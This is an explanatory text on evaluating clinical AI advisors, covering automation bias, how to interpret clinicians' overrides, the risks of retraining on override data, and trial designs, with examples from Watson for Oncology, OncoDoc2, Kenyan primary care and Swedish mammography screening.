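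Explanations have a poor record of protecting users from bad advice. The heat maps in Jabbour's trial failed to protect clinicians, and convincing citations in the CORA study were associated with more harmful switching. Explanations may help more when users can check them against a rule. *Physicians' Attitudes Towards the Advice of a Guideline-Based Decision Support System* examined 394 decisions by tumor boards using OncoDoc2, the French decision-tree program, which can give bad advice if someone enters a patient's details wrongly. The boards complied with the guidelines in 86.8% of decisions but with the program in only 75.4%, so in at least 11.4% they followed the guidelines against the program's advice. An oncologist using Watson had no such rule to consult, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

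The ChatGPT trial shows that physicians can still be misled after a 20-hour course, but how much the course helped is hard to judge because all the participants had taken it. Medical experience probably protects physicians more than such training does. In a small simulation of 20 residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among those with more radiology training. The mammography results agree, but a hospital that buys an advisor because it lacks specialists can't rely on their experience as a safeguard.

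Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each AI output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Probabilities would have given Watson's users more information than three colors did, but only if users understood what the probabilities measured. The students in the Hungarian study saw a confidence score on which 0% meant the model was undecided, but some may have thought it meant the model was almost certainly wrong.

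Developers can also change what the system shows. After the mammography study, the researchers advised vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. *From model failure to system harm* mentions another approach, withholding some recommendations. With the CORA study's switching rates, the formula for the change in accuracy shows that withholding advice helps only for kinds of cases where the user is right and the advisor wrong at least 1.8 times as often as the reverse (0.643 ÷ 0.354).

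### Following advice when nobody can check it

Most of these measures assume a user who could have reached the right answer alone. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no oncologists, a generalist's first decision might have been little better than a guess. *From model failure to system harm* cites research arguing that human oversight requires knowledge, time to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. The hospital's doctors lacked the necessary knowledge, though they may have had the other three.

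Following Watson may still have been the Mongolian doctors' best choice. Suppose they would have chosen an acceptable treatment for half their patients without it. The blinded panel in Bangkok found Watson's treatment acceptable for 76% of patients and Bumrungrad's for 85%. If the advice was as good in Mongolia, always following it would have raised the Mongolian doctors' rate from 50% to 76%, but lowered the rate of Bumrungrad's oncologists from 85% to 76%. Near-total obedience could therefore be sensible in one hospital and harmful in another. This comparison is only an illustration, because the 50% is invented, the patients were different, and the only account of the Mongolian hospital's success comes from Nan Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital.

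Even a generalist can recognize active tuberculosis, failing kidneys or a pregnancy, so following Watson's advice to give a drug that is dangerous for such a patient would be automation bias at any hospital. A short checklist of these conditions would cost little, but it would not help with a poor choice between two chemotherapy regimens, which only an oncologist could question. To check those choices, the hospital could have sent a random sample of cases, along with the most serious ones, to a specialist elsewhere. If it could have afforded to send every case, the fair comparison for Watson would have been that specialist's advice, not a generalist working alone.

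## What clinicians' rejections of advice reveal

Doctors still reject some of an advisor's advice in routine use, when nobody is planting errors in it. An override is a recorded decision not to follow a recommendation. Overrides may be the first sign of a fault in the advice, but they are hard to interpret.

A low override rate may mean that the advice is good, or that clinicians accept it uncritically because of automation bias. A high rate may mean that the advice is bad, that it doesn't suit the hospital, or that clinicians have seen so many alerts that they dismiss them unread, a problem called alert fatigue. An evaluator needs a fuller record of each decision to tell these explanations apart.

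| What to record | Mistake an evaluator may make without it |
|---|---|
| The advice as the doctor saw it | Judging the doctor by advice that did not appear on the screen |
| The advisor's version | Blaming the current version for a fault that developers have already fixed |
| The doctor's first choice | Crediting the advisor with decisions the doctor had already made |
| The doctor's final choice | Counting a postponed decision as a rejection |
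| The stated reason | Taking an unavailable drug for a medical objection |
| What later happened to the patient | Overlooking harm that followed a reasonable-looking decision |

It is easy to neglect recording what clinicians would choose before they see the advice. Oehring and colleagues report that oncologists in the study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients changed only 5% of their decisions after seeing Watson for Oncology's options. A log of only their final choices would have made their existing agreement with the program look like acceptance of its advice. Patient outcomes also need careful interpretation, because a patient who does badly after a doctor rejects advice might have done just as badly had the doctor followed it.

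### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 recommendations, 120 of them wrong, and doctors at each hospital override 100. At Hospital A, 90 of the overrides reject wrong advice, compared with only 20 at Hospital B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice | 90 | 20 |
| Overrides of right advice | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors accept | 30 | 100 |
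| Share of accepted advice that is wrong | 3.3% | 11.1% |

Doctors at both hospitals override 10% of recommendations, but Hospital B's doctors accept more than three times as many wrong ones. If Hospital B's doctors had rejected 100 recommendations at random, they would have caught about 12 wrong ones, so their judgment adds little.

An evaluator can tell the hospitals apart by asking independent experts to judge a random sample of accepted recommendations from each. In samples of 170, the experts would find about 6 wrong recommendations at Hospital A and 19 at Hospital B. Samples of this size have an 80% chance of confirming the difference, by the formula given earlier for comparing two rates.

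Reviewing the overrides would also show that only a fifth of Hospital B's were justified, but it can't show how much wrong advice doctors accept. Doctors at a third hospital might receive 400 wrong recommendations and reject 90, as many as Hospital A's doctors did. Their overrides would look just as good as Hospital A's, although they accepted the other 310.

### Medication alerts

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts, which prescribing software displays when an order may conflict with a patient's allergies, kidney function or other drugs. Overrides of a cancer advisor raise the same problems of interpretation, but the override rates from this research can't be applied to it because medication alerts are much more frequent than treatment recommendations.

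*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Reviewers found 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 14.3% of the others. An evaluator who looked only at override rates would have worried about the kidney alerts, even though overrides of the other alerts were more often inappropriate. Five of the studies also looked for injuries from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase.

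A study that reviews only overrides has the same blind spot as an evaluator at Hospital A. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, avoided it by sampling both accepted and overridden alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They chose 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, then drew 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged both the alert and the response.

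| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Inappropriate alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The physicians responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts, but they would have scored about the same by ignoring every alert, because 354 of the 382 were irrelevant to the patient. They responded wrongly to 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. The reviewers' agreement on the responses was only fair (a kappa of 0.28), so the exact counts are uncertain.

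The log was also an inaccurate record of what the physicians had done. Many had deleted an order when the alert appeared, then entered the same order again within 48 hours. When Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, the total rose to 355. Physicians had therefore overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts that the log listed as accepted. An earlier study at the hospital, based only on logs, had reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% here. Part of that gap may come from the choice of often-overridden alerts and from a change in the hospital's alert database.

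### Reasons that explain little

Hospitals often ask doctors why they override an alert, but the answers may be useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors selected "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so about four-fifths of the records don't show why the doctor disagreed. Doctors typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

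The doctors' decisions were better than their documentation. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% appropriate. They also found that 80.1% of the alerts had been triggered correctly under the software's rules. Both figures can be high because an alert can follow the rules correctly even when a patient's circumstances justify an exception.

Clinicians sometimes override an alert because they want more information before acting, not because they reject its advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A hospital that counted these as disagreements would have greatly overstated its doctors' objections to the advice.

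Timing also causes overrides. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that appeared if physicians opened a form before the pharmacists had finished with it, and told them to verify the patient's home medications. The physicians were right to dismiss the alert at that moment, even though its advice was sound.

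An evaluator can check for alert fatigue by testing whether acceptance falls as the number of alerts rises. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) did this with 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over time. This suggests that sending fewer reminders would help more than redesigning old ones, although clinicians who received more reminders may also have had patients who were harder to treat.

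### Overrides of AI recommendations

Most studies of AI advice published in 2025 and 2026 concern diagnosis, where reviewers can more often establish the right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final one. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33.

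Those 33 rejections were clearly justified. The other 71 include cases where the AI was right and cases where both the AI and the clinician were wrong, and the published totals don't separate them. Professors ended up with the correct diagnosis after 11 of their 26 rejections, senior residents after 14 of 30, and junior residents after only 8 of 48. A rejection by a junior resident was therefore much weaker evidence of a fault in the AI.

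The first choices also showed that in 33 assessments, clinicians began with the correct diagnosis, saw that the AI agreed and then changed to a wrong one. A record of disagreements would have missed this.

Clinicians in other specialties also disregard correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a video trial on Barrett's esophagus, which can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions.

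Override rates also depend on how difficult the cases are. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 14.9% of diagnoses labeled "high confidence" and 49.3% of those labeled "moderate transparency". The paper concludes that greater transparency reduces overrides. But a language model assigned the labels, partly according to how ambiguous the patient's records were, so clinicians may have disagreed with the AI more often because the cases were harder.

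In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026), disagreements between cardiologists and the AI were concentrated among patients with several risk factors for heart disease. A hospital with sicker patients could therefore have more overrides even if its doctors and its advisor were no worse than those elsewhere. The cardiologists surveyed said that when an AI system contradicted them, they would most often order more tests. A record that ends on the day of the advice would leave out the decision they eventually made.

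### Departures from cancer guidelines

The reasons tumor boards give for departing from guidelines are more informative than the Saudi hospitals' menu entries. *Proefschrift datagedreven beslisondersteuning borstkanker*, Hendriks's doctoral thesis, includes a study of Oncoguide, the Dutch decision-tree program. A researcher attended tumor board meetings and noted the boards' reasons. Of 296 patients with complete data, the board's recommendation matched the guideline for 249, matched it subject to a condition such as another test for 24, and departed from it for 23. The boards explained 16 of the 23 departures. They never saw Oncoguide's advice, so they were not overriding it, but their reasons show what doctors might object to.

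The most common reason for rejecting the advice was enrollment in a clinical trial, followed by specific tumor characteristics and the patient's other illnesses. Age and an outdated guideline came up less often, and a patient's preference only once. The study supports this ranking but not exact shares, because its counts are inconsistent. It lists trial enrollment ten times for colorectal cancer, although the boards explained only four rejections for that cancer.

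These reasons have different implications for an advisor. A clinician who rejects advice because the patient is enrolled in a trial isn't criticizing the standard advice. If the reason is that the patient has another illness, the advisor may not have been given a relevant fact, or may have failed to use it. If the advice relied on an outdated guideline, developers should correct that fault at every hospital.

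Boards record their reasons less reliably when nobody is observing them. Hendriks, Verbeek and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical decision trees support systematic evaluation of multidisciplinary team recommendations*, examined the records of 394 breast cancer patients at one Dutch hospital. Of the 46 patients with complete data for decisions about immediate breast reconstruction, 42 had a board recommendation that did not match the guideline and no reason in the notes. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that boards may leave out a patient's wishes, an internal agreement not to offer a treatment, or the treatment's limited availability at the hospital. The last two are local practice, which someone reading only the notes would not see.

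*Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* (2026) reviews 11 studies in which breast cancer boards followed guidelines in 69% to 98% of cases. Six found lower agreement for older patients. As with the Sydney board, this could reflect either frailty or a habit of treating older patients less. One study found that older patients with HER2-positive cancer were less likely to receive chemotherapy and trastuzumab, but did not examine how this affected them.

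Some hospitals and insurers narrow a guideline by setting a treatment pathway, a preferred plan for each kind of patient. If a guideline allows three drug combinations and the pathway prefers one, a doctor who chooses either of the other two departs from the pathway but still follows the guideline. Such departures may reflect only a difference in preference or price, so evaluators should count them separately from those that break the guideline.

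### Edits to radiotherapy outlines

A doctor can also accept part of a recommendation. When software outlines a tumor on a scan before radiotherapy, the doctor may move one edge and keep the rest, which a yes-or-no override record can't represent. Evaluators often measure such edits with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × volume inside both outlines ÷ (volume of the first + volume of the second).

Suppose the software outlines 100 cubic centimeters and two doctors each add 10. The first adds a thin layer around the whole outline, and the second adds a cancerous lymph node that the software missed. Both edits give a Dice score of 200 ÷ 210, or 95%, but only the second corrects a serious error. The evaluator should therefore keep the original and edited outlines, along with the reason for the change.

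If one doctor widens every organ outline the software draws and colleagues leave similar ones alone, the edits probably reflect that doctor's style. If all the doctors correct the same organ in the same place, the software is probably wrong. An unchanged outline may be correct, or the doctor may not have checked it closely. To find out, the evaluator can take a random sample of scans with unchanged outlines and ask other doctors to outline them without seeing the software's version.

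### Local misfit or error

Comparing overrides by hospital, reason and clinician can help separate advice that doesn't fit locally from advice that is wrong everywhere. Suppose an advisor recommends drug P for 100 patients at each of three hospitals, and a standard dose of drug Q for another 100 at each. Doctors override the advice on P 62 times at one hospital but 5 and 7 times at the others. They override the advice on Q 31, 28 and 35 times at the three hospitals.

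The rejections of P suggest local misfit, especially if most doctors at the first hospital write that insurance doesn't cover the drug. The rejections of Q suggest an error in the advice, especially if doctors at all three hospitals mention poor kidney function. But an error can also appear at just one hospital, for example if its computers send the advisor old kidney results. And if all three hospitals are in Korea, their doctors may all be rejecting the same New York habit, so the evaluator still has to read a sample of the cases.

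Clinicians' backgrounds, including which profession they trained in and whether they once worked at the source institution, may also help explain why they reject advice. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, but both groups rejected nearly all of them, with acceptance rates of 0.9% and 0.2%.

A few clinicians can also account for a large share of the records. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts about drugs and kidney function. They overrode 90.5% of their alerts, compared with 70% for the others. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, and the rate was only slightly higher for prescribers who overrode less often.

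Clinicians who often override advice can have good reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care, sampling eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Reviewers found 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The hospital network had already screened out many unimportant alerts, so these clinicians were not just dismissing obviously unimportant ones.

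### Retraining on overrides

Hospitals A and B show how training can go wrong when developers treat overrides as corrections and teach the advisor to give the doctor's choice next time. Developers may be tempted to do this because the labels cost almost nothing and keep arriving as treatment changes.

Suppose that doctors who reject wrong advice always choose a right treatment, and that those who reject right advice always choose a wrong one. If the developers train on the final choices in all 1,000 cases, Hospital A supplies 40 wrong labels (30 wrong recommendations its doctors accepted and 10 right ones they rejected), fewer than the advisor's original 120 errors. Hospital B supplies 180 wrong labels (100 + 80), so retraining there would probably make the advisor worse, even though the two hospitals have identical override rates.

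Training only on the overrides doesn't solve the problem. At Hospital B, 80 of the 100 corrections would be wrong. At Hospital A, 90 would be right, but the advisor would learn nothing about the 30 mistakes that nobody questioned. Those are likely to include its most convincing mistakes and any that its users habitually make too.

Retraining the advisor on clinicians' overrides can also replace one institution's preferences with another's, even if every override is defensible. If it were retrained on overrides from the Chinese hospital that gave lung cancer patients chemotherapy and radiation one after the other, it would learn to recommend that schedule. Its concordance with that hospital's doctors would rise, but if the developers sent the updated version to other hospitals, patients there would receive advice based on the Chinese hospital's practice instead of New York's.

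Pooling overrides from many hospitals reduces any one hospital's influence, but busy hospitals and frequent overriders would still have more influence than others. If the overrides in the kidney alert study had been used as corrections, 40 prescribers would have supplied about half of them. In the ear study, junior residents made 48 of the 104 rejections, more than either other group, and were the least likely to end up with the right diagnosis.

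Hospitals face a simpler version of this decision when they consider switching off alerts that doctors usually override. In the Seoul sample, switching off all 20 kinds of alert would have removed 354 irrelevant alerts and 28 relevant ones. Doctors had responded appropriately to only 13 of the 28, so the loss might be acceptable, depending on how much harm those 13 alerts prevented.

Overrides are safer as a guide to which advice needs review. Independent experts can judge the disputed cases, along with a random sample of accepted ones, without knowing which treatment the advisor recommended. Developers can then retrain on the errors the experts confirm and leave out cases where both treatments are defensible. Local facts, such as drug availability, belong in the hospital's own drug list, not the retraining data.

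## Trials that measure decisions and patient outcomes

Independent experts can judge which disputed advice was wrong, but their judgments don't show whether patients do better when doctors have an AI advisor. Finding that out requires comparing patients whose doctors had the advice with similar patients whose doctors did not. IBM sold Watson for Oncology without making this comparison. By September 2017, according to Scientific American, the company had run no clinical trial of the program's effectiveness and had completed none of its planned studies of the effect on doctors and patients.

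### Four designs

In silent running, as in HemaGuide's trial at Heidelberg, the advisor makes recommendations, but they aren't used in treating patients. A before-and-after study compares a hospital's results before and after it adopts an advisor. A randomized trial uses chance to decide which patients, clinicians or whole clinics get the advisor's recommendations. The table begins with the design that provides the least evidence of the advisor's effect on patients.

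| Design | What it can establish | Can it expose inherited practice? | Can it expose automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | What the advisor would have recommended | Yes, if panels from several hospitals review the disagreements | Only if users see the advice and record a decision before and after |
| Before-and-after | Whether decisions or outcomes changed when the advisor arrived | Not if success means following the advisor | Not if success means following the advisor |
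| Randomization by patient | Whether the advice caused a difference, if little leaks between the groups | Partly, as worse outcomes | Partly, as worse outcomes |
| Randomization by clinic or clinician | Whether the advice caused a difference, with less leakage | Partly, and differences between clinics may show where the advice fits badly | Partly, as worse outcomes |

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change too. A hospital may hire a new surgeon or gain access to a new drug in the same year, and doctors may take more care because they know someone is studying them. Randomization balances these influences between the groups, apart from chance differences, along with unrecorded factors, such as patients' frailty, that make ordinary outcome records misleading.

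When a trial measures patient outcomes, the evaluator doesn't have to decide whose preferences are right. If an advisor trained in New York recommends a regimen that suits patients in Bangkok badly, and doctors there follow the advice, their patients will do worse than those whose doctors worked without the advisor. Outcomes alone won't show whether the cause was a preference learned in New York, some other error in the advice, or the doctors' failure to notice a warning sign. To find the cause, the evaluator also needs to record what the doctors decided before seeing the advice and why, or run a separate experiment with errors deliberately added to the advice.

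Randomizing by patient can hide part of an advisor's effect when one doctor treats both groups. Suppose an advisor recommends giving chemotherapy and radiation together, and this persuades a doctor who used to give them one after the other. The doctor may then do the same for the next patient, even if that patient is in the group without advice. If the advice raises the share of right treatments from 60% to 80%, and half of that gain also occurs in the comparison group, the trial will compare 80% with 70%. It will need about 290 patients per group instead of 79 to detect the difference, and its estimate will still be only half the true effect.

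Advice based on inherited practice probably leaks into the control group more easily than other advice, because it is often a rule that a doctor can apply to every patient, whereas a warning about one patient's kidneys has little bearing on the next patient. Assigning each doctor to one trial group prevents this, although doctors in different groups may still discuss the advice. A tumor board makes decisions together, so all its members have to be assigned to the same trial group.

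### Advice that never reached patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a language model at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, using a variant of silent running. Community health workers with three years' training saw each patient and drafted a care plan. The model commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The physician also provided all the treatment, which protected patients from bad advice but meant the study couldn't measure the advice's effect on their health.

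The health workers found the feedback helpful and, in response, changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Three academic physicians who read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans more highly, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The examining physicians' ratings cover only 491 visits because a software error initially always showed them the unassisted plan before the revised one.

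Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. After the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

The academic reviewers had only the written notes, and feedback can make a note more complete and consistent without making the plan fit the patient better. Panels that judge a treatment advisor from written cases have the same weakness, even when the review is blinded. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had noted, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was only part of the problem.

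The paired plans also show how the health workers used the advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as toward them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's choices, so their review filtered out little of the unhelpful advice. But the physicians worked for the company that ran the clinics and had trained in its protocols, so moving closer to their choices partly meant moving closer to the company's own practice.

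A randomized experiment can measure physicians' decisions without measuring patient outcomes. *First, do NOHARM* describes an April 2026 experiment in which 101 board-certified physicians each worked through six consultation cases. They used conventional resources for two, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two and any resource they liked for two, in a balanced order. This can show whether the model improves answers, but no patients were being treated, so the researchers couldn't measure effects on health.

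### Compliance in French breast cancer meetings

The evaluation of OncoDoc2, the French decision-tree program, shows how an endpoint can measure whether clinicians follow a system instead of whether the system helps. *Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* (2007) compared tumor board decisions at Tenon hospital in Paris before and after the board began using the program. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* lists 316 patients and a rise in guideline adherence from 79.2% to 93.4%.

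The study measured adherence to a guideline from CancerEst, a regional group. OncoDoc2 encodes the same guideline, so the study measured how often the board chose what the program's rules prescribe. Patients probably benefited if the guideline was good, but if part of it was out of date or reflected a habit of Paris hospitals, the program would have spread that fault and still raised the adherence rate.

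Before the program was introduced, the main cause of noncompliance was missing steps in treatment plans, and these omissions became much rarer afterward. That could have benefited patients, since a patient might miss radiation because nobody planned it. But a board can also agree on radiation and neglect to write it down, in which case the program improved the record without changing the treatment. Checking which treatments patients received would have shown whether care had improved or only the records had.

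A later trial, *Impact of OncoDoc2 on Guideline Compliance in the Management of Breast Cancer*, used a stronger design with a similar endpoint. According to its registry entry from Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris, the researchers planned to measure compliance at each of six cancer centers in the Paris area, then randomly assign three centers to use OncoDoc2 in their meetings and three to work without it. They expected 70% compliance without the program and 90% with it, and calculated that they needed 59 decisions per center. The trial enrolled 816 patients.

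Randomizing by center prevented a board from learning the program's rules on one patient and applying them to the next. But with only three centers per group, one unusual board could noticeably shift the result. The endpoint was compliance with OncoDoc2's recommendations, and the entry lists no measure of survival, relapse or side effects. Boards with the program also had to justify every departure from its advice. That requirement alone could raise compliance, partly by discouraging departures that would have been good for the patient, and automation bias would then count as success.

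Other cancer trials have used the same kind of endpoint. In *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (Patkar, Hurt and colleagues, 2006), 24 British breast clinicians assessed patients with suspected cancer, with and without a guideline program. They made 60 of a possible 120 deviations from the guideline without the program and 16 with it. This is strong evidence that software can get clinicians to follow a guideline, but whether they should follow it depends on how good the guideline is.

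### Blinded choices and live care in Toronto

Researchers at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto compared machine-made and human-made radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer. Their study, *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (2021) by McIntosh and colleagues, had two phases of 50 patients each. In the first, the patients had already received treatment, so the oncologists' choice between the two plans could not affect their care. In the second, the patient received whichever plan the oncologist chose. In both phases, the oncologists did not know which plan came from the machine.

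| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan clinically acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |

The machine's plans remained about as acceptable when a patient was waiting, but the oncologists chose them much less often, 61% of the time. With 50 patients, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 75%. The study therefore doesn't establish that oncologists preferred the machine's plans in live care, although the combined rate of 72% might suggest it.

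The oncologists didn't know which plan was the machine's, so distrust can't explain the drop unless they recognized its style. The title of UHN's announcement, *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), nevertheless presents the drop as a matter of trust. The oncologists may have looked at both plans more closely in the second phase, when a patient's treatment depended on the choice, or given more weight to rare complications. The second 50 patients may also have differed from the first, since patients weren't randomly assigned to the phases. Whatever the cause, most studies of treatment advisors resemble the first phase, so their approval rates may be too high.

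The study was poorly suited to detecting habits that the software had picked up from the hospital's doctors. The software had learned from the plans of 99 earlier patients at Princess Margaret, and Princess Margaret's own oncologists judged the results. Any habit they shared would have looked to them like good planning. The software went on to plan treatment for most of the hospital's prostate cancer patients. The problem matters less while the software is used only there than it would if another hospital bought it.

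The clearest practical gain was a drop in median planning time from 118 hours to 47. None of the reported measures shows whether fewer cancers returned or patients had fewer side effects. Another machine-planning trial, of radioactive implants for prostate cancer, has the same limitation. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* reports that the machine's plans were no worse than manual ones in radiation dose at implantation and 30 days later. Dose is a more objective measure than an oncologist's preference, but it is still a proxy for control of the cancer.

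SHIELD-RT, a randomized study of patients having radiotherapy, came closer to measuring what matters to patients. *Recent trends of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that an algorithm sorted patients using routine health records, and that acute care visits during treatment fell. That outcome does not depend on whether experts approve of the algorithm. However, the project's full name, given in Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2022), *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic*, refers to "high intensity evaluation" during radiation, meaning closer monitoring. The result supports using an algorithm to decide who needs that monitoring, which is easier than choosing the treatment.

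### Language-model advice in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on language-model advice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians use AI Consult, which checks their notes during a visit and flags possible errors. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool and found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes. Penda Health ran the study with OpenAI, and employees of both wrote the paper.

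Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three-year diplomas, to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They randomized officers because they doubted that an officer who used the tool only some of the time could keep its advice from influencing the rest of their work. Even so, 306 patients saw officers from both groups, and the researchers had to exclude them from the analysis.

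Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true odds could have been anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the advice improved patients' outcomes.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were distributed so differently across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another, 585 of 675 were in the comparison group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, the raw results partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result is more trustworthy, but it depends on how well the statistical model separates the effects of clinic and advice.

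Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better notes in the AI group, with 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, emphasizes these findings. But correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescribing and treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. As in Nigeria, the benefit was clearest in reviews of the notes.

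Some of the potential benefit may have been lost because officers ignored good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, and the experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases in which officers followed the advice fully and all 82 in which the experts had not rated it safe and appropriate, there were at least 439 cases in which officers departed from advice the experts approved and the experts considered that decision unjustified.

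The trial was also a limited test of local fit. The estimated effect favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics and varied little among them, so there was no sign that the advice helped at some clinics and did harm at others. But all 16 belonged to one company in the same part of Kenya, so the results can't show how the advice would work elsewhere.

### Cancers that appear later

*Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have randomized trials. The largest advantage of a screening trial is that missed cancers can be discovered later. A woman whose mammogram looked clear may find a lump a year afterward, and a biopsy can then confirm that it is cancer. By counting these interval cancers, which appear between screenings, researchers can check screening without relying on the readers' opinion of the mammogram.

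Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used this check in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned each woman to standard screening, in which two radiologists read the mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Leakage was probably a small problem even where a radiologist read for both groups, because a radiologist learns little about one woman's mammogram from the marks on another's.

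| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. They succeeded, because the rate was 12% lower with AI and the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. They did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless treats the fall as an established benefit. Confirming a fall of this size would take about 590,000 women in each group, according to the formula for comparing two rates.

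The counts also show why an independent check is useful. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Taken at face value, this means most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed in that time. Finding them early may still have helped, since some would have grown by the next screening, but others might never have harmed the woman. The share of cancers found at screening can't be used to tell these possibilities apart, because it rises whenever readers find more cancers, including harmless ones.

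The developers had trained the system on more than 200,000 examinations from many institutions in over ten countries, so it was less likely than Watson for Oncology to reflect one hospital's habits. The trial used only one type of mammography machine, at four Swedish sites, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

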